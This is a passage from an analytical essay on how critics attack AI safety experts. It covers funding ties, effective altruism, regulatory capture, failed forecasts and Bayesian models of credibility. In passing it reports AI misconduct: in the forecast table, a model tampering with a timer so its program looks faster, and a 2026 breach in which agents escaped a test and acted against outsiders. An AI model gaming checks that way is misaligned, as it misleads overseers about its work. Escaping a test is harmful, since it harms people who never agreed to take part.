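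David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was right to tell Politico that there "should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Congress is short of technical staff, and somebody has to pay for them, but Zwetsloot wouldn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Publishing that figure would have done him little harm.

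The astroturf charge is therefore true of some of the organisations but false of the protesters. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the field. An individual expert can't change that, but she can refuse to work with groups that conceal their funding. Sympathisers have complained that Public First Action does this, in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

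### Effective altruism and FTX

Critics also say the experts are an effective-altruist clique, disgraced by its connection with Sam Bankman-Fried. Many of them do come from one small social world. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey by the movement's online forum in which 70 percent of members leaned left, 75 percent were white, 69 percent were male, and the average age was 32. Donors also paid to recruit more people like them. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to build a talent pipeline to fight rogue AI, including a fellowship worth as much as $80,000 a year for student leaders. Open Philanthropy replied that this sum was its total AI spending over eight years and that less than 5 percent went to student activities.

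This narrowness was partly a choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field grew from the belief that a few very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could save the world without asking anyone's permission. People in the field kept quiet because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller written as a warning, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But their caution left them with few allies outside their circle when the attacks came.

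Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how hard the clique charge is to settle. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he trained any large model, and that the press missed this. Ben Goertzel is a veteran AI researcher rather than a party figure, but he has spent decades trying to build the kind of AI that Coxon fears. He says Coxon held a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology that had reportedly taken money from the movement's funds. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, reads foundation filings as showing that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel admits the figure is "online gossip at this point", because he couldn't find public records of who received the awards.

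If Coxon did take the scholarship, he should have said so when he resigned, and it would have done him little harm. Taking the scholarship would not make his warning false or insincere. Goertzel himself calls the alarm "heartfelt", and Coxon reportedly left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest.

The link with FTX is real, though much of the money went to one company. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the stake for more than $1.3 billion, which helped repay the customers FTX had defrauded. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, and its whole team resigned on the day FTX went bankrupt, according to American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Only part of the $132 million was for AI safety.

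Recipients of FTX money did not all respond the same way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group where METR began, had received $1.25 million. It announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and, by 2024, had returned it less legal and administrative costs. It also acknowledged that this was easier for a group that hadn't yet spent the money. CAIS had received $6.5 million, and Nover reported that a year after the collapse, FTX's new managers were still looking at whether they could get it back.

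Most grantees could not have known in early 2022 that Bankman-Fried was stealing, but some of the movement's leaders had less excuse. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of them about his dishonesty and poor management years before FTX failed. The warnings did not concern the later fraud, but they gave the leaders good reason not to let him become the face of the movement. Those leaders made an avoidable mistake, for which evaluators who had never met him were not responsible.

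The charge goes too far when it treats effective altruism and AI safety as one organisation. Hinton and Bengio did not come to their views through effective altruism. Some groups close to the movement want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

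The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that a network around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion in six years, and the New York Post reported this as money spent by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's presentation deceptive. It also noted that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a pro-Trump organisation.

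An individual expert mostly can't change the FTX link, so her best course is to be open about it. Amodei may be right that he doesn't belong to the movement, but his denial draws attention to how close to it he has been. Holden Karnofsky, his brother-in-law and former roommate, co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's first organisations, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026).

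### Rules that suit Anthropic

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the best case for the charge of regulatory capture in 2023, long before Sacks did. At the time, some senators wanted to require companies to hold a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji told Politico that only some firms could cope with licensing, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing. So had Jason Matheny, head of RAND, who also sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, though he had no financial stake in the company.

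Safety advocates made this look worse than it was. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed colleagues at other organisations a detailed licensing plan and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides. RAND said the plan wasn't final. That may well be true, but anyone who gives Congress a plan that could protect the largest companies should expect suspicion if he also asks for secrecy.

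Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued the opposite. He said that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on the companies that build them and so favour start-ups and independent researchers who don't.

Raji and Levine can both be right, depending on which companies a rule covers. If audits and reports cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up earning $50 million would spend 10 percent of its revenue on them and a company earning $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent, so a rule that covered both would favor the bigger one. California's SB 53 would barely affect a start-up, because it puts its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the same cost would be less than 1 percent of revenue. On this evidence, the charge that safety rules crush small firms is a fair objection to the licensing plans of 2023 and largely false about the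 law that California passed.

The charge that safety rules would hurt open models is harder to judge. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't switch off copies on other people's computers or control how people use them. If it were liable for the damage those copies cause, it might stop publishing. Fei-Fei Li made a version of this argument against SB 1047. Safety experts reply that this lack of control is also why an open model can be dangerous. Publishing models and preventing harm are both good, and here they conflict, so someone could hold either view without being corrupt.

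The companies' behaviour counts against a general plot to use regulation to benefit incumbents. If the rules served incumbents as a group, OpenAI, Google and Meta would not have fought SB 1047. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's president gave money to the network that wants light rules.

Anthropic could still gain at the expense of its rivals. It already published safety plans of the kind SB 53 requires, so complying costs it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Its funding of Public First helps a network that wants to spread such rules. It may also believe in them, and nobody outside the company can separate the two motives. Public First made matters worse by presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when, as Transformer pointed out, its only disclosed donor was Anthropic,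 a company worth $380 billion.

Researchers with grants from Moskovitz have a more distant connection with Anthropic. He invested in the company in 2021, but has promised to put any returns into his philanthropy.

### Forecasts that failed

Opponents often say that the "doomers" have been wrong before, and some have. These are some of the best-known cases, with what had happened by late 2026.

| Who and when | Forecast or warning | What happened |
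|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, around 2000 | Advanced nanotechnology by about 2010, probably ending in human extinction | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists; Hinton has said that he was wrong about the timing |
| Amodei and co-authors, 2016 | AI systems would find ways to cheat on the goals people set them | Right; METR found in 2025 that an OpenAI model had tampered with a timer to make its program look faster |
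| OpenAI, 2019 | The full GPT-2 language model was too risky to release | Overcautious; OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks | Unclear; no such attack is publicly known, but Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a new model would help |
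| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, April 2025 | A scenario in which AI overtakes the best programmers in early 2027 and may wipe out humanity by about 2030 | Too early to say; Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that progress was running somewhat slower |

The failed predictions are less damaging than they look. Hinton's was optimistic about AI, and he made it years before he began to warn about the technology. Yudkowsky made his when he was very young and has since disowned much of his writing from that time, but it's fair to hold it against him because he still speaks with great certainty. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, did so in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

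Critics often count the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, as another failed prediction, because the labs ignored it and no disaster followed. But the letter did not forecast a disaster within six months, so the absence of one does not prove it right or wrong.

A period without a catastrophe generally counts heavily against some warnings and hardly at all against others. Suppose one expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years, spread evenly, and another gives a 50 percent chance within three years. If three years pass without one, the first expert had given that outcome a probability of about 99 percent and the second 50 percent. A reader who had trusted them equally should now think the first about twice as likely to be right, a difference that is lost when people lump both together as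 "doomers".

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 counts in the experts' favour. They had warned for years that AI agents might escape a test and act against people who had never agreed to take part, and OpenAI's agents did. But the breach was far from an extinction event, and it is little evidence for Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that two safety researchers at Anthropic backed his account, one of them calling it "broadly accurate". Their support shows that others share his fears, but not how likely those fears are to come true.

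So the charge is true of some individuals but not of the field. The avoidable mistake is to attach a memorable date to an outcome that nobody knows how to predict, and then say nothing when the date passes. *AI 2027* will soon test whether safety experts can avoid this mistake, because it has a year in its title and opponents will quote it in December 2027 whatever its authors said about uncertainty. One of them, Kokotajlo, has at least revised his estimates in public.

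### Experts who disagree

The last charge is that the experts present a minority view as expert opinion. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He thinks that today's language models have no real grasp of the physical world, can't plan and won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that it therefore makes little sense to regulate a kind of machine nobody knows how to build. He worked for Meta until late 2025 and has since started his own AI company, so his interests deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's, and so does his record. In 2022 he said that even a far larger language model wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within about a year models could answer that correctly.

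Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in a way that is harder to answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. But they expect hospitals, courts and companies to adapt slowly however fast the models improve, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. That would give people time to notice and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example through better cybersecurity, than keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

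Their disagreement with safety experts is mainly about speed and remedies. They favour measures that would give policymakers better evidence, such as incident reporting. A senator could believe Narayanan over Hinton and still vote for much of what SB 53 requires.

Surveys show that AI researchers are divided over the risk and that concern isn't limited to a fringe. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 percent. Most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who worry may have been more likely to respond. Still, 5 percent is much higher than "no scientific support" would suggest and much lower than Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

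For his 2025 survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, will lead a machine to protect itself and gather resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

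Safety experts may take this to mean that their critics haven't done the reading, and that could be part of the explanation. But people who find an argument silly rarely study it, just as astronomers know less astrology than astrologers do. Field's sample is also small, and the survey can't show whether learning the concepts made anybody more worried. An experiment could test that by teaching the concepts to a random half of the respondents.

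Some of the sharpest critics are on the left. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the focus on catastrophe to Politico as "speculative science fiction" that borders on "fearmongering". He and Raji feared that it would distract Congress from harms that AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of AI dismiss talk of extinction as part of an industry hype campaign, since a company that says its product could end the world is also calling it very powerful.

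The hype theory is more plausible for chief executives than for people who have given up money to warn about AI. The pro-safety blogger thezvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about these fears, and that some employees have to resign before they can speak. This is a reasonable point but not a conclusive one, because a company may want its chief executive to sound grave on stage and its engineers to stay quiet.

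Legislation since 2023 also gives little support to the fear that talk of catastrophic risk would distract lawmakers from AI's present harms. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. The Take It Down Act of 2025, one of the few federal laws to touch AI, deals with sexual images posted without consent, including fake ones. Congress has passed nothing on catastrophic risk. Raji and Venkatasubramanian may have lost staff time and attention to the safety experts, but lawmakers still acted on present harms.

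Disagreement of this kind isn't misconduct, and experts can't end it by behaving better. They can misdescribe it, by telling a committee that "the experts" expect catastrophe when the median answer is 5 percent. They can also treat people who worry about present harms as rivals, as some in the field did for years, though that has begun to change. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute persuaded Ralph Nader and labour unions to endorse a declaration that Steve Bannon also endorsed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of its headings was "Accountability for AI companies", which Raji wanted in 2023.

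## Can opponents hold down experts who make no mistakes?

Some experts under attack have done nothing to deserve the charges. An evaluator who publishes her tests, names her funders and never predicts when a catastrophe will happen can still face a senator who suspects that everyone in her field serves the same rich donors. Economists and philosophers have modeled listeners like that senator, and in several of their models honest experts fail to persuade the listener.

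### A listener who suspects the whole group

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the senator believes that the experts who warn about AI are either all honest or all "bought", meaning they work for people who profit from alarm. She gives probability r to their being honest. Honest experts always warn if the danger is real, and if it isn't, each warns by mistake 20 percent of the time. Bought experts always warn.

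If the danger is real, all n experts will warn her, whichever kind they are. If it isn't, a bought group will still warn her unanimously, but an honest group will do so only with probability 0.2^n. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds of danger by the ratio of these chances, which is

1 / (1 − r + r × 0.2^n)

As n grows, 0.2^n shrinks towards zero and the multiplier approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − r). The table gives the senator's belief in the danger if she started at 30 percent.

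| Probability that the group is honest | One warning | Two warnings | Three warnings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 91% | 98% | None |
| 90% | 60% | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |

She would have to be almost 98 percent sure of the group's honesty before any number of warnings could make her 95 percent sure of the danger.

In this model, better conduct means fewer false alarms. If the experts raised no false alarms, a single warning would leave a senator who is 90 percent sure of their honesty 81 percent sure that the danger is real, instead of 60 percent. For a senator who is only 50 percent sure of their honesty, the same improvement would add less than 5 points. So an attack on the experts' motives that moves a senator from 90 percent to 50 limits how far a warning can convince her, and it also removes most of the benefit of being careful.

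More warnings of the same kind, such as another open letter with more signatures, can't repair the damage and would make a senator more suspicious. Bought experts were certain to warn her, but honest experts might not have. After a long run of unanimous warnings, the senator who began 50 percent sure that the experts were honest would be only 23 percent sure.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same kind of limit in police line-ups. They assumed a 1 percent chance that the police had botched the line-up in a way that made each witness 90 percent likely to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could make his guilt 95 percent certain. Past a certain point, further witnesses who agreed reduced the probability of guilt. Real witnesses often fail to recognise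 a guilty man, so a long run without a single miss suggests that something is wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule in the Talmud that a defendant in a capital case goes free if all the judges vote to convict.

The senator should reason the same way if honest experts sometimes miss a real danger. Suppose they miss it 10 percent of the time and she is 90 percent sure they are honest. Her belief in the danger peaks at 75 percent after three unanimous warnings, then falls to 64 percent after ten and 47 percent after twenty. Nine warnings and one dissent would persuade her of the danger far more than ten warnings, because bought experts never dissent.

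### Accusations that need not be believed

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, model a company that tries to create suspicion like the senator's. In their model, a campaign group knows how serious some harm is and can lobby a lawmaker who doesn't. A "moderate" group lobbies only when the harm is serious, while a "radical" one always lobbies. The radical group therefore behaves like the bought experts, and the lawmaker's belief after hearing from the group has the same ceiling.

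The company gains nothing by just calling the group radical, because it would do so whether or not it was true. It can do better by paying for a public investigation that sometimes clears the group. In their example, the lawmaker starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the group is radical. The investigators always call a radical group radical, and they call a moderate one radical half the time. The lawmaker knows the investigation is rigged this way, but a verdict of "radical" should still raise her suspicion from 10 percent to 18.

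That may be enough to stop a bill. A lawmaker who was 30 percent sure of the harm would become 81 percent sure after the group lobbied her, but only 70 percent sure if she had heard the verdict first. If she needs to be 75 percent sure before giving a bill scarce staff time, the verdict stops the bill. An honest group would get such a verdict half the time, through no fault of its own. The company also takes a risk, because a lawmaker whom the investigation reassures will trust the group completely and regulate more strictly.

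The White House memo against effective altruism is close to a bare accusation, because its author was very unlikely to circulate a favourable one. A lawmaker who understood that should have ignored the memo. The Dossier's attack on Humans First deserved more attention because others could confirm that the Center for AI Safety had started the group.

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon assume that a company won't bury an investigation that clears its opponents, even though it would prefer to, and they concede that this is a strong assumption. As an alternative, they consider a think tank that argues against regulation and employs both serious scholars and advocates. They point to the American Enterprise Institute, where one scholar had supported carbon taxes and another had described the climate movement as a secular religion. Lawmakers would ignore a think tank that employed only advocates, and if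 everyone there were scrupulous, its silence when the harm was serious would confirm the campaigners' case. With the right mixture, a lawmaker who hears from both sides can't tell whom to believe and does nothing.

### Paid critics

Opponents can also pay people to disagree with the experts. Suppose that an honest critic publicly denies the danger with probability 0.2 if it is real and 0.6 if it isn't. Hearing from one critic then cuts the senator's odds of danger to a third of what they were. If warnings, however many, had raised her probability of danger to 81 percent, one critic would lower it to 59 percent and a second to 32 percent, about where she began.

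If she knows that half of all critics are paid to deny the danger whether or not it is real, a denial is weaker evidence. She would hear one with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't, so each denial lowers her odds only to three quarters of what they were. One denial then lowers her confidence that the danger is real from 81 percent to 76, and a second lowers it to 71.

People who pay critics therefore have much to gain by hiding the payments. According to *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, news and social media can amplify people who contradict a scientific consensus without indicating their expertise or interests. Some of the people named as critics may not be critics. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* gives the example of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which purported to refute the consensus on climate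 change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

### Misleading policymakers with true results

A campaign can mislead policymakers without attacking anyone's honesty or paying critics. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows this with a simulated network of scientists comparing two actions, such as medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, those who favour B try it several times and share the results with linked colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually all come to agree that B is better.

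Policymakers in the model run no tests. They start out doubtful about B and listen to some or all of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A sees every scientist's results and can reach every policymaker.

His cheaper strategy is selective sharing, in which he passes on only the results that happen to favour A. If B works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will, by chance, find it working less than half the time. Twenty scientists running such studies will produce about five misleading results a round, all of them genuine. Over a wide range of settings, the scientists found the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

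In the other strategy, biased production, the propagandist runs his own studies with the same methods as everyone else and publishes only those that favour A. He does best by making each study as small as possible. With a budget of 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. Weatherall and colleagues find that selective sharing often works better, especially when many scientists are working on a hard question, and it costs much less.

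Policymakers are harder to fool if they listen to more of the scientists, if B is much better than A, or if the studies are large. With 100 trials, the share of misleading studies falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it falls below 0.1 percent. Adding scientists whom the policymakers never hear from doesn't help against selective sharing and often makes things worse, because it gives the propagandist more studies to choose from. A long scientific debate also helps the propagandist when he is winning.

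Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. In another simulation, a reporter shared one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. This is a poor argument against interviewing Yann LeCun alongside Geoffrey Hinton, because the simulated scientists had come to agree and AI researchers haven't.

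The policymakers in the model do not take into account that one source sends them only unfavorable results about B. Some of them also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern stayed much the same.

The model also requires a question that scientists can test repeatedly, and nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. But evaluators do test AI systems repeatedly, and a dangerous behaviour may appear in only some of the tests. A lobbyist could show Congress only the tests in which a system behaved well, and a safety campaigner could show only the others. Evaluators could make this selective reporting harder by pooling their small tests into large ones before publishing, as the paper recommends for science generally.

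### When doubt is worth buying

Paying for doubt works only up to a point. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models an industry that can produce reports that its pollution is harmless. Citizens mistake the reports for independent science, and the government bases regulation on citizens' beliefs.

As scientists become more convinced of the harm, the industry has to spend more to hold public opinion in place, until at a certain level of scientific confidence it stops spending completely. In an earlier version of the paper, Bramoullé and Orset (2015) give an example in which the industry spends nothing until scientists are 30 percent sure that the pollution is harmful. It then keeps citizens at 30 percent until scientists are 97 percent sure. When it stops spending, citizens' belief jumps to the scientists' level.

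To keep citizens only 30 percent sure of harm, the industry's reports must divide the odds of harm by 21 when scientists are 90 percent sure, and by 75 when scientists are 97 percent sure. The first few reports hardly move people who are almost certain, so a small campaign would waste money, and the industry goes straight from funding a big campaign to funding none.

If the AI companies' political groups behave this way, a rise in their spending may mean that the experts are winning the scientific argument, but it could equally mean that an election is coming. The campaign also looks unlikely to end suddenly any time soon, since AI researchers are far from 97 percent agreement that AI will cause a catastrophe.

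The model assumes a single industry with a single interest, whereas Anthropic funds the other side. Bramoullé and Orset think a rival lobby would probably make the industry spend more, but could also make it give up sooner. Public First may therefore have led opponents to spend more, at least for a while.

They also found that an independent agency should decide how much research to fund. A government that follows public opinion may severely underfund research that would alarm people, or fund only enough to leave the industry room to create doubt. When harm is likely, an independent agency would pay for much more research, because the industry has little room to create doubt when scientists are close to certain. In the example, if scientists start out 90 percent sure of the harm, the government that follows opinion achieves about 10 percent of the best possible welfare, and the agency achieves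 about 53 percent.

### What gets past the ceiling

Evidence from people the senator doesn't lump together with the experts can raise her confidence past the ceiling. Suppose she is 50 percent sure that any one group is honest, but she judges each group separately. Two groups could raise her confidence from 30 percent to 63, and four could raise it to 87, which is more than one group could manage even if she were 90 percent sure it was honest. This helps explain why opponents try so hard to connect the groups. If she accepts that METR, Anthropic and the academics all belong to one effective-altruist network, their four warnings should move her no more than one group's warning would.

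Events can also persuade people whom the experts' warnings no longer move, if nobody thinks the experts staged the events. Suppose an incident like the Hugging Face breach is five times as likely to happen if the danger is real. It would raise the senator who was stuck at 46 percent to 81 percent, the level that a much more trusted group could reach by warning her. She and the experts may disagree about whether "five times" is right, but they would be arguing about AI rather than about who pays whom.

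Experts can gain credibility by making a sacrifice that a bought expert wouldn't be willing to make. Suppose that 30 percent of honest experts who believe in the danger would give up a well-paid job to say so, but only 1 percent of bought experts would. If the senator began 50 percent sure that the group was honest, one such resignation would raise that to 93 percent. It would also raise her belief in the danger from 30 percent to 65 percent, and further ordinary warnings from the same group could then raise it as high as 93 percent. Her habit of judging the experts as a group now helps them, because one person's resignation makes her trust them all more.

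Jacob Coxon, for example, recently left Anthropic before his shares vested. But giving up money shows only that money wasn't his motive. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, radical groups also pay to lobby, even when the harm isn't serious, because they want strict rules regardless. A resignation should impress a senator who thinks the experts have been bought, but one who thinks they belong to a "doomer cult" may see it as just what a cult member would do.

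An unwelcome admission weakens both suspicions, because neither a bought expert nor a zealot would readily announce that the danger looked smaller or further off than she had said. When Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI progress was running somewhat slower than in his *AI 2027* scenario, he gave people a reason to believe his other forecasts. An evaluator likewise gives people a reason to believe her each time she reports that a model has passed her tests. Admissions like these can raise the ceiling itself, because they change what the senator thinks of the group's motives.

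Disclosing who pays the critics keeps hidden money from pushing the senator far below the ceiling, though it doesn't raise the ceiling. Hidden money also hurts honest critics. If she knows that half of the critics are paid but not which half, she will discount Arvind Narayanan's arguments as heavily as those of someone paid to read a script. To know which critics are paid and treat him fairly, she would need the client lists that firms such as Urban Legend keep private.

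### Do people really suspect the whole group?

The ceiling depends on the senator's assumption that the experts are either all honest or all bought. If she instead gave each expert a separate 50 percent chance of being bought, every warning would multiply her odds by 1.67. Five warnings would raise her estimate from 30 percent to 85 percent, ten would raise it to 99 percent, and there would be no ceiling. But even a 10 percent chance that a single donor controls all the experts would cap her estimate at 81 percent again, however many there were.

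Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Learning from and about scientists*. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, people rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias.

Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point on average. As agreement rose, people also rated the scientists in the majority as more skilled and more biased, which is reasonable if agreement can come from either competence or collusion. But in a separate sample of 1,446 people, agreement had little effect on how biased the scientists seemed, so the finding about bias is less secure.

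About a quarter of the people in the group of 847 believed less as agreement rose. According to *Rational Irrationality* (2016), a small number of American conservatives reacted this way to news of a consensus because they actively distrusted climate scientists. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of Orchinik and colleagues' participants lowered their belief, but random variation in people's answers would produce a drop about half the time even if those last two points made no real difference to anyone.

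Most people in the study moved towards the experts as agreement grew, so the senator's suspicion of the whole group is a minority reaction, at least on climate change. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of AI, where the experts don't agree and the attacks are more recent.

The honest experts in the model also make their mistakes independently, which favours them. Many AI safety researchers have read the same books and worked for the same organisations, so one bad argument could mislead them all. If the senator thought there was a 5 percent chance that this had happened, her belief couldn't pass 90 percent even if she were certain they were all honest. That limit doesn't come from opponents, and the experts could raise it by recruiting people with different training and taking their critics' arguments seriously.

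The senator can also become more confident that the experts are honest without the experts sacrificing anything. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science. It raised their belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, on top of the effect of hearing about the consensus, and seems to have worked by making the scientists look more skilled, not less biased. The gain was small, and AI safety researchers have a much shorter history to describe.

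## What do experiments show about discrediting an expert?

Orchinik and colleagues' paragraph on the history of climate science raised belief by about two points out of 100. Other researchers have given people a reason to distrust a scientist and measured how far their belief in his claims fell. The drop can be five to seven times as large as that gain, though beliefs are easier to change when people have never heard the claim before.

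### Attacks on motives, integrity, training and data

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named scientist. The researchers invented the claims or chose obscure ones, so that students would not already have firm opinions. Of the 12 claims under study, six appeared alone and the other six were each followed by a sentence attacking the scientist or his research. Students rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim without an attack.

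In one example, a Dr. Martinez says a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, students then read that his study had no control group, that he had faked data in it, that he had faked data in an earlier paper, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that his degree came from a university with very low standards, or that colleagues thought him sloppy. The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

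The table shows how many points each attack took off a claim's rating. The effect size, in brackets, is that fall divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings varied. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in this study | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
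| Faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Paid by a company that gains from the claim | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Degree from a weak university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four attacks did about equal harm, with differences within the range of chance. The last two did no reliable harm. A consulting contract hurt a claim about as much as a real flaw in the research, such as a missing control group. Faking the study's data did no more damage than either, even though it discredits both the researcher and his evidence. Barnes and colleagues suggest that one serious attack may leave little trust for another to destroy.

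Careful work protects an evaluator against the charge that her study had no control group, but not against a charge about who paid for it, which was just as damaging in these experiments. Vague insults to her competence, which she might worry about most, did little damage. Calling her a "doomer" may also do little damage if people hear it as mere name-calling, but it could do more if they take it to mean that she is a zealot who would sound the alarm whatever the evidence.

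The experiment is also some evidence against the weak version of the ceiling claim, which holds that opponents don't reduce the credibility of experts who make no mistakes. Nobody said that Dr. Martinez's consulting had affected his research, but he chose to take the money, so he isn't a perfect example of a blameless expert. Because the scientists' conduct was otherwise identical, the experiment can't show whether better conduct still helps someone under attack.

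The experiment probably exaggerates what a political attack would do, for three reasons. The questionnaire presented each accusation as fact, and in some cases said an ethics committee had established it, whereas readers of the White House memo know that a political adviser wrote it. The scientists had no chance to reply. And the consultant was praising a product whose maker paid him, while a safety researcher funded by Moskovitz's philanthropy has no product to sell. Earlier studies that Barnes and colleagues cite found that people trusted research less when a company had paid for it than when a university had, and a philanthropist with strong opinions falls somewhere between the two.

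Readers with scientific training may also react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scientists said that a researcher's credibility depended much more on the quality of his methods than on the source of his funding. If so, an attack on its funders should hurt METR's credibility less with a congressional committee's technical staff than with voters. But the scientists were rating how important each factor was, and people may be more swayed by money than they admit.

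### When experts damage their own credibility

Many scientists fear that arguing for a policy will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in 2014 and published the results in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a report of carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy. Participants then rated Wilson's competence, integrity and goodwill.

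Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for limits on emissions from coal plants, as when he only reported evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos. Conservatives rated him lower than others did whether or not he advocated anything, one of the researchers wrote in The Conversation. Their lower ratings therefore seem more like the disadvantage described in the middle version of the ceiling claim than a punishment for anything he did.

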